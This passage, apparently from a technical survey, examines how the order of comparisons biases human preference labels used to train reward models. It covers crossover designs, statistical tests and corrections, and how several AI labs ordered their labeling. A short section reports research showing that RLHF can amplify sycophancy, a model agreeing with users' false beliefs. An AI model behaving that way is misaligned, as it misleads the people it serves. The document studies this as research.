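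In *DesignSequence*, Nonyane and Theobald provide tasting-study sequences that spread the types out within a single queue. Each sequence is a lead-in followed by blocks, with every type appearing once per block and every ordered pair once per sequence. They found such sequences for every number of types from 6 to 34. None exist for three, four or five types, so a project with five item types has to rotate the starting point or accept some unevenness.

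#### Experience in tasting and imaging studies

Tasting studies resemble labeling in that people judge one item after another, their senses tire, and a strong sample can alter the taste of the next. *Design and analysis of factorial sensory experiments with carry-over effects* illustrates this carry-over with a wine tasting. *Design of sensory multi-session trials with preparation constraints* covers trials with too many products for one sitting. Researchers split these trials into sessions to avoid fatigue and need a balanced order within each session.

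Brain-imaging researchers use cycles because the brain's response to one stimulus depends on the stimulus before it. Nonyane and Theobald mention a study with 28 stimuli, for which a complete sequence takes 785 presentations. *Representational similarity analysis reveals cue-independent spatial representations for landmarks and self-motion cues* (2025) used eight de Bruijn sequences, which are cycles that contain every combination of a given length once. These sequences balanced the order within each scanning run, and Latin squares balanced the order of the runs. A labeling project could likewise balance the order of comparisons within a session and the order of different kinds of session.

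In *The endless visuomotor calibration of reach-to-grasp actions*, Volcic and Domini (2018) used such a cycle to measure how an object's current and previous distances affect grasping. Participants repeatedly grasped the same object at one of four distances. Each participant had their own sequence of 145 trials, with one lead-in trial and nine appearances of each of the 16 ordered pairs of distances. People opened their fingers up to 6.3 mm wider for the nearest position than for the farthest. The distance on the previous trial had an effect of up to 2.7 mm in the opposite direction, even though several seconds passed between grasps. Because every distance preceded every other equally often, neither effect could distort the other.

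None of these experiments concerned paired preferences. The orders can be used for labeling without change, but the sizes of the effects can't.

For each new set of runs in the monkey study, the researchers drew four pairs of trials at random from a larger pool and balanced the order within that selection. They abandoned this procedure after 14 sessions because some trials were being repeated more than others. The same could happen in a labeling project that balances item types perfectly but doesn't track how many labels each comparison has received.

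### Which designs are optimal

Statisticians have proved that balanced designs are the best possible under certain conditions. The usual standard is universal optimality, which means that a design is best on every criterion in a broad family, including the average and largest variance of the estimated type effects. Type effects are the differences between item types after allowing for carryover. Shah and colleagues summarize the main results for designs in which each person's sequence has as many positions as there are item types.

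| Theorem | What balanced uniform designs estimate best | Competing designs |
|---|---|---|
| Hedayat and Afsarinejad, 1978 | Type effects and carryover | Uniform designs only |
| Cheng and Wu, 1980 | Carryover | Any design in which no type follows itself |
| Kunert, 1984 | Type effects | All designs, if there is one annotator per type (with at least three types) or two per type (with at least six) |

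A later extension of Kunert's theorem allows up to $(t-1)/2$ annotators per type. For five types, the limit is two per type, or ten annotators, the number needed for one pair of Williams squares. A hundred annotators would be far above that limit, and Kunert also proved that balanced uniform designs stop being optimal once there are enough annotators. The best designs for large groups usually let some types appear more than once in a person's sequence.

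This hardly matters in practice. Shah and colleagues calculated the efficiency of a family of balanced designs against all possible competitors and found that it was at least 0.99, so the loss is equivalent to at most one annotator in a hundred. The family, from a 1952 paper by H. D. Patterson, includes designs for annotators who can't judge every type. For example, fourteen annotators could cover seven types with four comparisons each, and every ordered pair would still occur once.

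The theory is more favorable to the designer when a lead-in is added. *On Optimality and Construction of Circular Repeated-Measurements Designs* (Bailey, Cameron and colleagues, 2014) discusses designs in which each participant's lead-in is the same as their final treatment. Kunert showed that the balanced versions are optimal among all such designs, including those that let a treatment follow itself.

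Cheng and Wu also proved strong optimality results for strongly balanced designs. These designs require the number of positions to be a multiple of the number of types, or one more than a multiple, and they tend to need many subjects. Labeling projects can meet both requirements more easily than clinical trials.

All of these theorems treat every comparison between types as equally important. If a project's main goal is to measure how several sensitive types differ from ordinary coding, using each type equally often is inefficient. In *Optimal and Efficient Crossover Designs for Comparing Test Treatments with a Control*, Hedayat and Yang (2005) construct designs for this case and expect the control, here ordinary coding, to need more appearances than any other treatment.

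The theorems also assume that effects add together, that each label's noise is independent of the others and equally large, and that carryover lasts for one comparison and is the same whatever type comes next. Independence is doubtful for annotators, whose standards may drift over a few minutes. Kunert and Martin proved in 2000 that, among designs that never repeat a type, one family is universally optimal for type effects even when noise is correlated, provided that the pattern of correlation is known. *Universally Optimal Multivariate Crossover Designs* (Niphadkar and Mukhopadhyay, 2023) describes these designs as orthogonal arrays, in which every ordered pair of different types occurs equally often in any two positions, adjacent or not.

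For five types, an orthogonal array can be built from the rows 01234, 02413, 03142 and 04321, which count modulo 5 in steps of 1, 2, 3 and 4. Repeatedly adding 1 to every entry, also modulo 5, gives all 20 orders. This design needs twice as many annotators as Williams's.

### When carryover behaves differently

#### Lasting more than one comparison

Penn State gives two reasons for considering only the immediate predecessor. Carryover from further back is usually negligible if immediate carryover is negligible, and designs that account for longer-range carryover are cumbersome. The first reason doesn't apply when immediate carryover is large. At Bing, judges' tendency to repeat their first label took more than ten labels to level off.

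The second reason is less convincing now that software builds the queue. In Williams's ten orders for five types, type 1 comes two places after type 0 three times, while type 2 never does. Ollis gives a design that avoids this imbalance without using more annotators. Its two starting rows are 0 1 3 4 2 and 0 4 2 1 3, and no ordered pair occurs more than twice at any one distance. He calls such designs Vatican and shows they exist for 4 to 14 types with two or more squares.

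For longer queues, a cycle can contain every ordered run of three types instead of every pair. With five types, this cycle has 125 places, so it fits into a queue of 200. But each additional predecessor makes the cycle five times longer, and covering every combination of a comparison and its last five predecessors would take 15,625 places. For carryover from more than two or three places back, projects have to rely on random order and a model of how carryover fades.

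#### In proportion to the direct effect

A treatment with a strong direct effect often also has a strong carryover effect. Zheng (2013), in *Optimal Crossover Designs for the Proportional Model*, studies a model in which carryover is a fixed multiple, $\lambda$, of the direct effect. If safety comparisons raise the share of cautious choices 20 percentage points above average and $\lambda$ is 0.3, they raise it by 6 points on the next comparison. $\lambda$ is positive for assimilation and negative for contrast. With five types, this model has one carryover parameter, while the standard model has four.

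The best design for the proportional model generally depends on $\lambda$ and the effects themselves, which nobody knows in advance. But Zheng proves that designs that are universally optimal under the standard model still protect best against a badly estimated contrast, whatever $\lambda$ is. An earlier result by Bailey and Kunert covers the average variance, but only for a limited range of $\lambda$, such as −1 to about 0.25 for five types in five positions.

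The order is therefore safe under either model. However, the proportional model may not suit preference labels, because it predicts carryover from a threat only if the threat itself gets an unusual share of cautious choices.

#### Different when a type follows itself

A second threat may be less shocking than the first. Researchers can allow for this with a model that Afsarinejad and Hedayat introduced in 2002, which gives each treatment one carryover effect when the same treatment follows it and another when a different treatment does. A fuller version lets carryover depend on both the preceding type and the current one, which adds 16 interaction terms when there are five types.

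If self-carryover differs from carryover between types, strong balance no longer cancels carryover in the raw averages. Suppose a safety comparison adds 6 points to a following coding comparison but only 2 to another safety comparison. In the ABBA set, carryover raises the coding average by 2.25 points and the safety average by 0.75, so safety's measured lead is again 1.5 points too small. The strongly balanced set includes enough safety–safety pairs to reveal the difference, so the analyst can correct for it, whereas a Williams square has none. Predicting what would happen if one team did only safety comparisons also requires those pairs.

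### Choices instead of measurements

Most of this theory is about continuous measurements such as blood pressure, where every observation is equally informative. But the information a preference label provides about a shift in log-odds is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of choosing a given response. A label on a pair that splits annotators 90–10 therefore provides 36% as much information as a label on a pair that splits them evenly.

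The optimal order for binary outcomes therefore depends on the probabilities that the experiment is meant to estimate. Niphadkar and Mukhopadhyay cite several papers since 2016 that look for optimal crossover designs in such models. This dependence matters little for close comparisons, because the information stays within 16% of its maximum when the probability is between 30% and 70%. A balanced order should be close to optimal there. To measure carryover precisely, a project should also use plenty of close pairs, which are the most informative and the most easily swayed.

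Balance cancels shifts in percentages but not in scores, which is a more serious problem for reward models. Suppose response A leads by 3 in log-odds, which gives it 95% of choices. Half of its labels follow a type of comparison that adds 1 to the lead, and the other half follow a type that subtracts 1. A gets 98% of choices in one half and 88% in the other, or 93% overall. A reward model trained on those labels would learn a lead of 2.6. The lead shrinks, as it does with a strong side habit, even though the shifts average zero and the order is perfectly balanced. Correcting this requires a model of the carryover.

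### Annotators who stop early

Longer sequences make it possible to estimate carryover, but they also give people more time to drop out. Koner lists this risk among the reasons researchers still choose two-period trials. Some orders quickly lose their balance when people drop out. If all four annotators in the four-type Williams square stop after three comparisons, four of the twelve ordered pairs are lost.

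An orthogonal array stays balanced much better when annotators stop early, because every two positions are balanced and remain so when the last few are removed. If the annotators using the 20 orders for five types all stop after three comparisons, every ordered pair still occurs twice in consecutive comparisons. If they stop at different points for reasons unrelated to their assigned orders, the balance is approximate.

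In a long queue, short cycles give similar protection against dropout. With five types, a cycle of pairs has 25 places. An annotator who stops after a lead-in and 120 comparisons has completed four cycles and most of a fifth, so each ordered pair has occurred four or five times. The 125-place cycle of triples guarantees equal counts only if the annotator reaches the end. A project therefore has to weigh protection against dropout and balance across more than the immediately preceding comparison.

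No order protects against annotators quitting because of what they have just seen. If people quit after runs of graphic threats, those who stay to label the next comparison are the ones who mind threats least, and carryover from safety comparisons will look smaller than it is. This is slightly more likely with strongly balanced cycles than with Williams rows, because strongly balanced cycles place one threat directly after another.

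## Estimating sequence effects and correcting preference labels

After annotators finish their queues, an analyst can test whether order affected the labels, estimate by how much, and predict what the annotators would have chosen under one stated condition. That prediction is the corrected label. The test needs almost no assumptions, but the estimate and prediction depend on a model.

### Testing with redrawn queues

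The project's software chose the order of each queue, so the analyst knows which other orders were possible. If predecessors have no effect, annotators would have given the same answers in any of those orders. The analyst can therefore redraw the order many times by the same rule, keep each comparison's answer fixed, and count how often the link between answers and predecessors is at least as strong as in the real order.

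Ham and colleagues built such a randomization test for forced-choice surveys. They analyze only each respondent's even-numbered choices. The software holds those choices and their profiles fixed and redraws all the odd-numbered profiles from the survey's original distribution. If 30 of 1,999 redraws give a statistic at least as large as the observed one, the p-value is 31/2,000, or about 0.016. The test is valid for any sample size and any pattern of tastes, even if a respondent's choices are correlated.

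They applied the carryover test to two studies. In one, 1,396 Americans each saw five pairs of immigrant profiles and chose one profile from each pair, and the p-value was 0.12. In the other, 1,583 people did the same with ten pairs of political candidates, and the p-value was 0.97. Similar tests for side and position also found no significant effects. The side test swaps the two profiles at random and reverses the recorded choice to match, and the position test shuffles the position numbers within each respondent.

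These results are only weak evidence that carryover was absent. The test statistic adds up the squared interactions between every attribute level in the previous pair and every level in the current one. The immigrant profiles have 50 levels, which makes 2,500 combinations, and the test used 2,792 choices, so it could easily miss a real effect in one combination. Researchers who suspect that threats make annotators cautious should test that effect alone, for instance by comparing how often annotators make cautious choices after safety comparisons and after coding comparisons.

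Annotation queues need a slightly different redraw because the comparisons come from a fixed list. The analyst can keep the comparisons at even positions in place and shuffle those at odd positions among themselves, separately for each annotator. For each answer at an even position, only the preceding comparison changes, so fatigue and slow drift don't raise the false-positive rate. In the hypothetical project with 100 annotators and 200 comparisons each, this test has about a 72% chance of detecting a 4-point difference between two predecessor types. Reshuffling whole queues and using every answer raises that to about 95%, but it tests the broader claim that order has no effect, so the exact guarantee on false positives no longer holds when annotators get tired.

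The redrawn queues have to follow the rule the software used to order comparisons. If the software never showed two safety comparisons in a row, they can't contain two in a row either. If all labelers worked through the same shuffled list, the analyst can only redraw the whole list at once, which leaves the test with little power. The project should therefore save the ordering rule along with the labels.

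Outsiders can't run this test without the queue orders. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest reconstructing sessions from timestamps and approximating a rater's recent exposure by the share of sensitive prompts in their last stretch of work. Their hypothesis is supported if preferences drift along with exposure, and weakened if preferences stay stable over time after controlling for topic, model version and guideline changes. They note that such proxies can't identify the mechanism.

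### Regression with order terms

To estimate the size of an effect, which the test doesn't do, the analyst fits the queue model, with its side, position and predecessor terms, as a logistic regression. With five item types and two attributes, such as caution and length, the regression has 11 order terms to estimate from 20,000 labels: eight predecessor coefficients (one type serves as the baseline), two slopes for position and one term for side habit.

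In 1977 the statisticians Davidson and Beaver extended the Bradley–Terry model with a term like the side term, to allow for order within a pair. Their model multiplies the odds of the item shown first by a factor, which is the same as adding a constant to its log-odds. Suppose annotators favor response A by 2.7 to 1 when neither side has an advantage. A factor of 1.65 for the left makes the odds about 4.5 to 1 when A is on the left and about 1.65 to 1 when it is on the right.

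The scores are harder to estimate than the order terms. If each of the 5,000 comparisons gets its own free score, the regression estimates each score from only four labels and overfits them, which inflates the order coefficients by about a third when effects are small. One remedy is conditional logistic regression, which uses only differences among the labels on the same comparison, so it doesn't have to estimate the scores. Another is to treat the scores as draws from a common distribution. A third is to estimate the order terms while training the reward model, which predicts scores from the text and doesn't need a separate parameter for each comparison.

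The standard errors should allow for correlation among one annotator's labels. The two survey studies that Ham and colleagues reanalyzed did this by clustering the errors by respondent. Clustering matters for carryover when people react differently to the same predecessor. In the hypothetical project, the 4-point difference has a standard error of 1.1 points if everyone has the same carryover. If individual carryover varies with a standard deviation of 10 points, the correct standard error is 1.5 points, and an ordinary regression would understate it.

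Clustering by annotator still treats different annotators as independent, though they may share a vendor, a schedule and a supervisor. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within groups, provide as much information as 48 independent raters. The 0.1 is an assumption, as nobody has measured this correlation for preference raters. Correlation within groups matters most for estimates of the overall level of caution. It affects a contrast between predecessor types much less, because the contrast compares labels from the same people, unless whole groups react differently to threats.

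### Predicting choices at a reference condition

To correct the labels, the analyst keeps the estimated scores and sets the order terms to match a stated reference condition. This could be a comparison in the middle of the queue, just after a coding comparison, judged by someone with no habit of favoring one side.

Suppose the drain question gets four labels, two of them just after a threat. In both the pair after a threat and the other pair, one annotator chose the direct response and one chose the cautious response. A plain Bradley–Terry model scores the responses equally. But if a threat adds 1 to the log-odds of choosing caution, the direct response did better than expected after the threats. The regression therefore scores it 0.5 higher, which means 62% of annotators would choose it in the reference condition.

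A project can make the same correction without editing labels. During training, it adds the order terms to the score difference for each label, and after training it drops them and keeps the scores. A vote for caution right after a threat then affects the scores less, because the order terms already account for part of it. If the two responses have equal scores, that vote changes the scores about half as much as an ordinary vote, while a vote for directness after a threat changes them about one and a half times as much.

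The project should report the reference condition it used with the results, because the data can't determine which reference condition is right. The corrected scores still include any carryover that all item types share.

### Why random order still shrinks the margins

Randomizing keeps opposite pulls from favoring either response, but the measured lead still shrinks, even when the pulls are modest.

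Suppose response A leads response B by 1 in log-odds, so annotators would choose A 73.1% of the time if position had no effect. But they favor the response on the left, which adds 0.5 to A's lead when A is on the left and subtracts 0.5 when it is on the right. They then choose A 81.8% of the time on the left and 62.2% on the right. The average is 72.0%, which corresponds to a lead of only 0.94. Averaging understates the lead because the curve that converts log-odds to percentages flattens as it approaches 100%, so adding 0.5 raises A's percentage less than subtracting 0.5 lowers it.

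| True lead | Measured lead with a pull of ±0.5 | Measured lead with a pull of ±1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 1.91 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 2.89 | 2.61 |

Adding a side term helps, because the software records which side each response was on. More labels don't help, because they only measure the 72.0% more precisely. If some annotators lean left and others lean right, a single side term will be close to zero and the margins will stay too small, so each annotator needs a separate term. With 200 labels per person, each term's standard error is about 0.15, which is small enough to correct a lean of 0.5.

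A uniform loss of 6% would be harmless. When developers train a language model against a reward model, they usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, and weakening that penalty by 6% would make up for the smaller leads. Uneven losses are worse. Suppose some predecessors add 1 to the weight on caution and others subtract 1. A response that leads by 1 because it is more cautious will have a measured lead of 0.80, but one that is equally cautious and leads by 1 because it is more accurate will keep its full lead. The reward model would then undervalue caution relative to accuracy, even though the changes to the weight on caution average zero.

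### A correction for sequential ratings

For ratings, there is a correction that uses the order of the items directly. Wang and Pananjady (2022), in *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation*, start from the fact that a judge who scores performers one at a time can compare each one only with those who came before. In their model, if the item at position $t$ ranks $r$-th from the bottom among the first $t$ items, its score is

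$$y_t = \frac{r}{t+1} + \text{noise}$$

The first item always gets about one half, because the judge has nothing to compare it with. Suppose five items appear in the order worst, third-best, second-best, best, second-worst. Without noise, their scores are 0.50, 0.67, 0.75, 0.80 and 0.33. The second-worst item scores lower than the worst.

The correction multiplies each score by $t+1$ to recover the item's rank among those seen so far, and inserts the item at that place in a running list. The last item's score of 0.33, multiplied by 6, gives a rank of 2, so it goes directly above the worst item, where it belongs. Without noise, this procedure always recovers the true ranking. Wang and Pananjady prove that its average error is proportional to the noise when all orders are equally likely, and that no other method can do better by more than a constant factor.

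The method assumes that the items have one true ranking, that judges correctly compare each new item with all the earlier ones, and that their own earlier scores don't influence them. The basic version also assumes that judges start with no expectations. A more general version represents their experience as a number of imaginary earlier items. The larger that number, the less the method changes the scores.

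Wang and Pananjady tested for sequence effects by showing crowd workers circles one at a time and asking them to judge how large each was relative to the whole set. Workers who had seen five small circles gave the next five, all large, an average of 9.0 on a ten-point scale. Workers who had already seen those five large circles gave them 6.8. In another experiment, the last of five circles was slightly larger than the first but came after three much larger ones. Of the 25 workers who correctly remembered which was larger, 16 still gave scores that contradicted their memory.

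The correction improved the rankings in both experiments, though in the first it needed a suitable number of imaginary items. In a third experiment, 240 workers saw five circles in all 120 possible orders. The raw scores did well, and the method overcorrected them, especially when it assumed little prior experience. The correction therefore helped most with orders chosen to mislead people and made results worse when the researchers balanced the orders. Wang and Pananjady recommend using it to aid discussion rather than to replace the scores, for example by flagging a job candidate whose corrected rank disagrees with the raw score.

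The method doesn't transfer directly to preference labels. It corrects for changes in a judge's scale, which already cancel within a comparison. A choice between left and right also can't show how a pair ranks among all earlier pairs, as a score of 0.33 can. Responses to different prompts have no common ranking to recover. The nearest equivalent to a score is a rating of preference strength, since earlier pairs can change what an annotator calls "much better". The method could perhaps correct these ratings, but its results with balanced orders are a reason to test it on a known ranking first.

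### From biased labels to the reward model

Collecting more labels averages out individual deviations but not a shift that annotators share. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk trace a shared shift through the later stages of training in their framework for rater-state bias, which is still an untested hypothesis. Their formulas also apply to carryover. Suppose safety comparisons make up 20% of a queue and each adds 6 percentage points to the share of cautious choices on the next comparison. Annotators would then choose the cautious response in an evenly matched pair 51.2% of the time on average, which corresponds to a gap of only 0.05 in the reward model's scores.

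The next stage can enlarge that gap. If training optimally balances reward against the penalty for departing from the original model, it multiplies the odds of the favored response by $e^{\text{gap}/\text{penalty strength}}$. With a penalty strength of 0.1, a gap of 0.05 multiplies the odds by about 1.6. A language model that was cautious half the time would then be cautious 62% of the time. Real training only approximates this optimum, and other differences in reward also matter, so this example illustrates what a small bias could do but isn't a forecast.

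Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyze the same path for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false belief. They prove that light training against a reward model increases a behavior if responses that show it get a higher average reward than those that don't. The effect also depends on how often the original model shows the behavior. In the example above, a model that was cautious 1% of the time would become cautious only 1.6% of the time.

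They also tested public reward models on prompts containing a false belief. For each prompt, they generated and scored 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. When they sampled several responses and kept the one with the highest score, agreement became more common on those prompts and less common on the others. The difference in average score therefore predicted whether agreement would increase or decrease, but the experiment didn't establish what caused the difference.

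To predict the gap from the labels, Shapira and colleagues average the log-odds over pairs in which only one response shows the behavior. Averaging percentages instead can give the wrong sign. If the cautious response gets 60% of the choices in nine pairs and 1% in a tenth, its average share is 54%, but its average log-odds are slightly negative. To learn whether carryover will make the reward model favor caution, an analyst should therefore measure carryover in log-odds, using pairs whose responses differ in caution.

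#### Shared and individual bias

*BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) separates shared bias from individual bias. It modifies direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference labels without a separate reward model. The modification adds a term for each annotator's bias toward an attribute the developer specifies, such as length. The trained model does not include these terms.

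They prove that the labels identify the differences between annotators' biases but not the average bias. Suppose one annotator favors longer responses by 1.5 in log-odds and another by 0.5, when the responses are otherwise equal. The true value of length could be 1, with biases of +0.5 and −0.5, or it could be 0, with biases of +1.5 and +0.5. Both explanations predict the same choices. The difference between two annotators' biases is identifiable only if they judged some of the same pairs, or are linked by a chain of annotators who each share pairs with the next, and those shared pairs differed in the relevant attribute, here length.

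The average bias across annotators matters most, because the language model is trained without information about who judged each response and so can't reproduce individual deviations. Ferrara and colleagues tested this by adding signatures to AI responses and simulating 60 annotators who favored certain names. Ordinary DPO raised the probability of a woman's name in the signature from 50% to 96% in the smaller of two models. BA-DPO with a single bias term for all annotators kept it at 55%, and adding a term for each annotator made almost no difference to the trained model.

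The simulation also shows that a single bias term can underestimate the average bias when annotators have opposing biases. A third of the annotators were biased against names associated with Black Americans, and the rest favored them. The average bias was 1.13 in favor of those names, but when responses were otherwise identical, annotators as a group preferred them by only 0.70 in log-odds. The single bias term was estimated at 0.62 to 0.68, and some of the bias remained in the trained model.

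The method was less effective with real annotators. On a dataset with 30,847 judgments by 227 people, DPO made the smaller model's answers 96 tokens longer, and BA-DPO removed about half of the increase. Developers have to judge how much of the increase to remove, because longer answers are sometimes better. By default, training starts from the original model's tendencies and treats the annotators' shared leaning as bias. A developer can choose a different target but can't tell from the labels which one is right.

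This method could use predecessor terms in place of annotator terms, although nobody appears to have tried it. Average carryover would have the same ambiguity, but random order would identify the differences in carryover between predecessor types.

### When a correction is worth making

Removing a bias adds variance. In a two-period crossover, discarding the second period to avoid carryover can nearly triple the standard error, according to Koner's formulas. Correction adds much less variance in long queues, because the analyst can keep all the labels.

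In the hypothetical project, a 6-point carryover from safety comparisons is about 0.24 in log-odds. If half of the pairs differ in caution, the project can estimate the carryover with a standard error of about 0.05, so correcting for it clearly helps. With only ten annotators who label 50 comparisons each, the standard error is about 0.32, and the correction would typically introduce more error than it removes.

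Correcting only when the estimate is statistically significant would bring back the problems of the two-stage crossover procedure. It is better to shrink the estimate toward zero, with more shrinkage for less precise estimates. If the analyst expects carryover effects to have a standard deviation of about 0.25, the correction would use 96% of the large project's estimate and 38% of the small one's. That standard deviation is an assumption, but shrinkage avoids a sudden switch between full correction and none.

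The correction hardly changes the score of any single comparison. If one of a comparison's four labels follows a safety comparison, the correction moves the score by about 0.06, far less than the score's standard error of about 1. The correction is worthwhile for a reward model because the shifts all go in the same direction across thousands of comparisons.

Using the wrong model can do more damage than estimating imprecisely. Ferrara and colleagues tested R-DPO, which penalizes length directly. It removed 77–89% of the added length, more than BA-DPO did, but left the trained model favoring shorter responses on pairs where length differed. Correcting for one attribute can also leave a bias in another. If threats make annotators favor an impersonal tone as well as caution, a regression with only a caution term will miss much of the effect. A regression that includes only the immediately preceding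 comparison will also miss longer-lasting carryover, capturing half of the total if carryover halves with each comparison.

Side terms are the safest correction, since the software randomizes the sides and every label helps estimate the habit of favoring one side. Predecessor terms are reasonable when the software shuffled each queue separately, the project has thousands of labels, and the analyst named the attribute in advance. Without randomization, differences between the comparisons themselves may look like carryover in the regression, and the correction could add bias.

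If the effect is large, the project can check the correction independently by collecting new labels in the reference condition and seeing whether the corrected scores predict them better than the uncorrected ones. For the drain question, where the predictions are 62% and 50%, about 140 new labels would usually be enough to tell which is more accurate. Distinguishing 51.2% from 50% would take about 13,600 labels, so for effects that small the project has to rely on the randomization and the model.

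## How preference-labeling pipelines order their work

Developers' accounts of preference labeling usually describe the annotators, guidelines and models in some detail, but rarely the order of the comparisons. In several well-known projects, developers could not have shuffled the comparisons in advance, because annotators wrote the prompts themselves and each choice led to the next comparison. Other projects gave annotators prepared comparisons, and software can counterbalance the order of these.

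Some newer training methods avoid the issue by not using human comparisons. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) build scoring rubrics and automatic checks from the prompts alone. But leading developers were still hiring human specialists to label data as of 2025, according to *HelpSteer3-Preference*.

### Rankings split into pairs

OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, on rankings. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes a team of about 40 contractors. For each prompt, they rated four to nine responses from 1 to 7 and then ranked them all. OpenAI split each ranking into pairs, so four responses gave 6 comparisons and nine gave 36.

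All the pairs from one ranking share the same position and predecessor. If a labeler has just read a threat and now favors caution, that can affect all 36 pairs. When OpenAI shuffled the pairs into one dataset for training, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, because pairs from the same ranking are highly correlated. Processing all the pairs from a prompt together solved the overfitting, but it doesn't remove a shift that the pairs share. An analyst looking for sequence effects should also keep each ranking's pairs together, or the standard errors will be much too small.

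Ranking adds a second sequence, the order of the responses within each task. A labeler who rates an excellent response first may be harsher on the next one. They can correct this at the ranking step, when they see the responses together. A project could also counterbalance the display order, for example with a Williams square.

The training set had 33,207 ranked prompts, or about 830 per contractor if they shared the work equally. That would be plenty for estimating each contractor's drift, but neither the methods section nor the appendix on data collection gives a rule for prompt order or session length.

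OpenAI also revised its instructions during the project, and the same team worked on both the training data and the main evaluations. Labelers put helpfulness first in the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. After months of rewarding helpfulness, a labeler might well have still favored it somewhat in those evaluations.

### Comparisons inside a conversation

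Anthropic collected its helpful-and-harmless data in live conversations, as described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). A crowdworker wrote a message, saw two responses, and chose one to continue with. A typical conversation contained about four comparisons.

Some carryover within a conversation is legitimate. The reward model's input includes the conversation so far, so the model can learn that the best second answer depends on the first. But the input omits the rejected response and the worker's previous conversation. If either affects the worker's next choice, the model can only learn the effect as if it came from the two responses being compared.

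Anthropic's data are rare in showing how paired preferences vary with position, though only within a conversation. The reward model predicted workers' choices somewhat better on the first turn than on later ones, and its accuracy barely changed after that. If workers had become steadily more careless, accuracy would probably have kept falling. But four comparisons are too few to show fatigue from a long session, and first turns may be easier to predict because they have less context.

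Switching between Anthropic's two tasks could have caused a more basic kind of carryover. In the helpfulness task, workers chose the more helpful and honest response. In the red-teaming task, they tried to provoke harmful behavior and chose the more harmful response. Early versions of the experiment had asked red-teamers to choose the less harmful response, which confused some of them and led to errors. A worker who alternated between the final versions of the tasks had to reverse the rule each time, and forgetting would produce a reversed label.

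Meta used a similar procedure for *Llama 2* (2023). Annotators wrote a prompt and chose between responses from two variants of the model. Helpfulness and safety had separate guidelines, and Meta trained a separate reward model for each. This separation limits how far a cautious standard from safety work can carry over into helpfulness judgments, but doesn't prevent it if the same people do both. Meta also mixed some data from each task into the training of the other reward model.

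When annotators write the prompts, their experience affects what they ask as well as how they judge. Anthropic generally discouraged repetition, and its researchers suspected that experienced workers drifted toward more esoteric conversations. A difference between a worker's first and five-hundredth comparison could therefore come from the prompt, the judgment, or both. Arena, a public site where visitors vote on answers from two anonymous chatbots, has the same problem because visitors choose their own questions.

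Researchers can still learn something about order from such data. Software can't randomize the next prompt, but it can randomize which models answer it and the side each response appears on. It can also insert a prepared comparison between conversations. If it picks the type of that comparison at random, the next few choices will show how carryover differs between types.

### Prepared comparisons

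HelpSteer3-Preference is closer to the crossover setting because annotators judged existing prompts and responses. More than 6,400 people contributed to its 40,476 samples. With three to five labels per sample, each person gave only about 19 to 32 labels on average, so estimates for most individual annotators would be very imprecise.

The project divided annotators into specialist pools for general, science, coding and multilingual tasks. Annotators outside the coding pool had to flag and skip anything that required coding ability. This design resembles a parallel trial. It avoids carryover from coding to general questions, but makes it hard to tell whether a difference between the subsets comes from the tasks or the annotators.

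Between one choice and the next, annotators also rated each response on five scales, wrote 50–250 words on how helpful it was, and then wrote a short justification of their preference. This writing might weaken the influence of the previous comparison. It could also strengthen that influence, since someone who has just explained why a response was too wordy may notice wordiness in the next pair.

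#### A check on side bias

To check for side bias, the HelpSteer3 researchers averaged the preference scores, which run from −3 (Response 1 is much better) to 3 (Response 2 is much better). The mean in the coding subset was −0.128, more than six standard errors from zero. If every preference had a strength of 2, Response 1 would have won about 53% of the time in that subset. The other three subsets all leaned slightly toward Response 2, which almost exactly canceled the coding lean and left an overall mean of −0.003.

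The researchers say the cause could be annotators' habits or an uneven allocation of models to the two positions. If software had assigned positions at random, one position would be very unlikely to get enough of the stronger responses to explain the coding result. Without random assignment, even a mean of zero doesn't rule out a preference for Response 1, because stronger models in the other position could offset it.

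#### Filtering by agreement

Keeping only the three labels that agree best can also interact with order. Suppose three annotators judge a pair after a coding question and slightly prefer Response 1 (−1), while two judge it after a threat and slightly prefer Response 2 (+1). The average is −0.2, but the filter keeps the first three labels and records −1. If three of the five had judged the pair after a threat, the filter would have recorded +1. Filtering removes a few unusual labels when most annotators were in similar circumstances, but it can also turn a near tie into a unanimous verdict that depends on what the annotators saw beforehand.

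The dataset's high agreement, a weighted kappa of 0.89, doesn't rule out sequence effects. The researchers attribute part of that agreement to the filtering, which also dropped samples whose three closest labels still differed by more than two points.

#### Several candidates and selected pairs

Community Alignment, a multilingual dataset, combines prepared prompts with live conversations. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports that annotators chose the best of four responses on each of two to four turns and wrote every prompt after the first. The median annotator completed 26 conversations, which required 52 to 104 choices.

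At least ten people labeled each of 2,582 prompts. This overlap helps in studying order because an analyst can compare choices on the same prompt when different items came before it, without estimating how good the responses are. The comparison works best on the first turn, before the conversations diverge. On that turn, three responses came from a method designed to make them differ, and the fourth was a default response from Meta's Llama model. Anyone using the data to study screen position should check that the default didn't always appear in the same place.

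How a pipeline selects comparisons can also affect their order. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* used a language model to rank 100 candidate pairs per participant, mainly by how much the two responses differed, and kept the top 15. If the software then showed these pairs in ranked order, the clearest would come first and the closest last. Annotators would seem to become less decisive with practice even if they had not changed. Shuffling the 15 pairs after selection avoids this.

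The table summarizes each project's main account of how it collected preferences. "Not stated" means only that this account gives no rule. The project may still have had one, and an appendix may describe it.

| Project | Order of comparisons | Randomized sides | Session length | Annotators per comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data | Follows the worker's conversation | Not stated | Not stated | One |
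| Llama 2 | Follows the annotator's prompts | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | Not stated | Not stated, but average lean reported | Not stated | Three to five |
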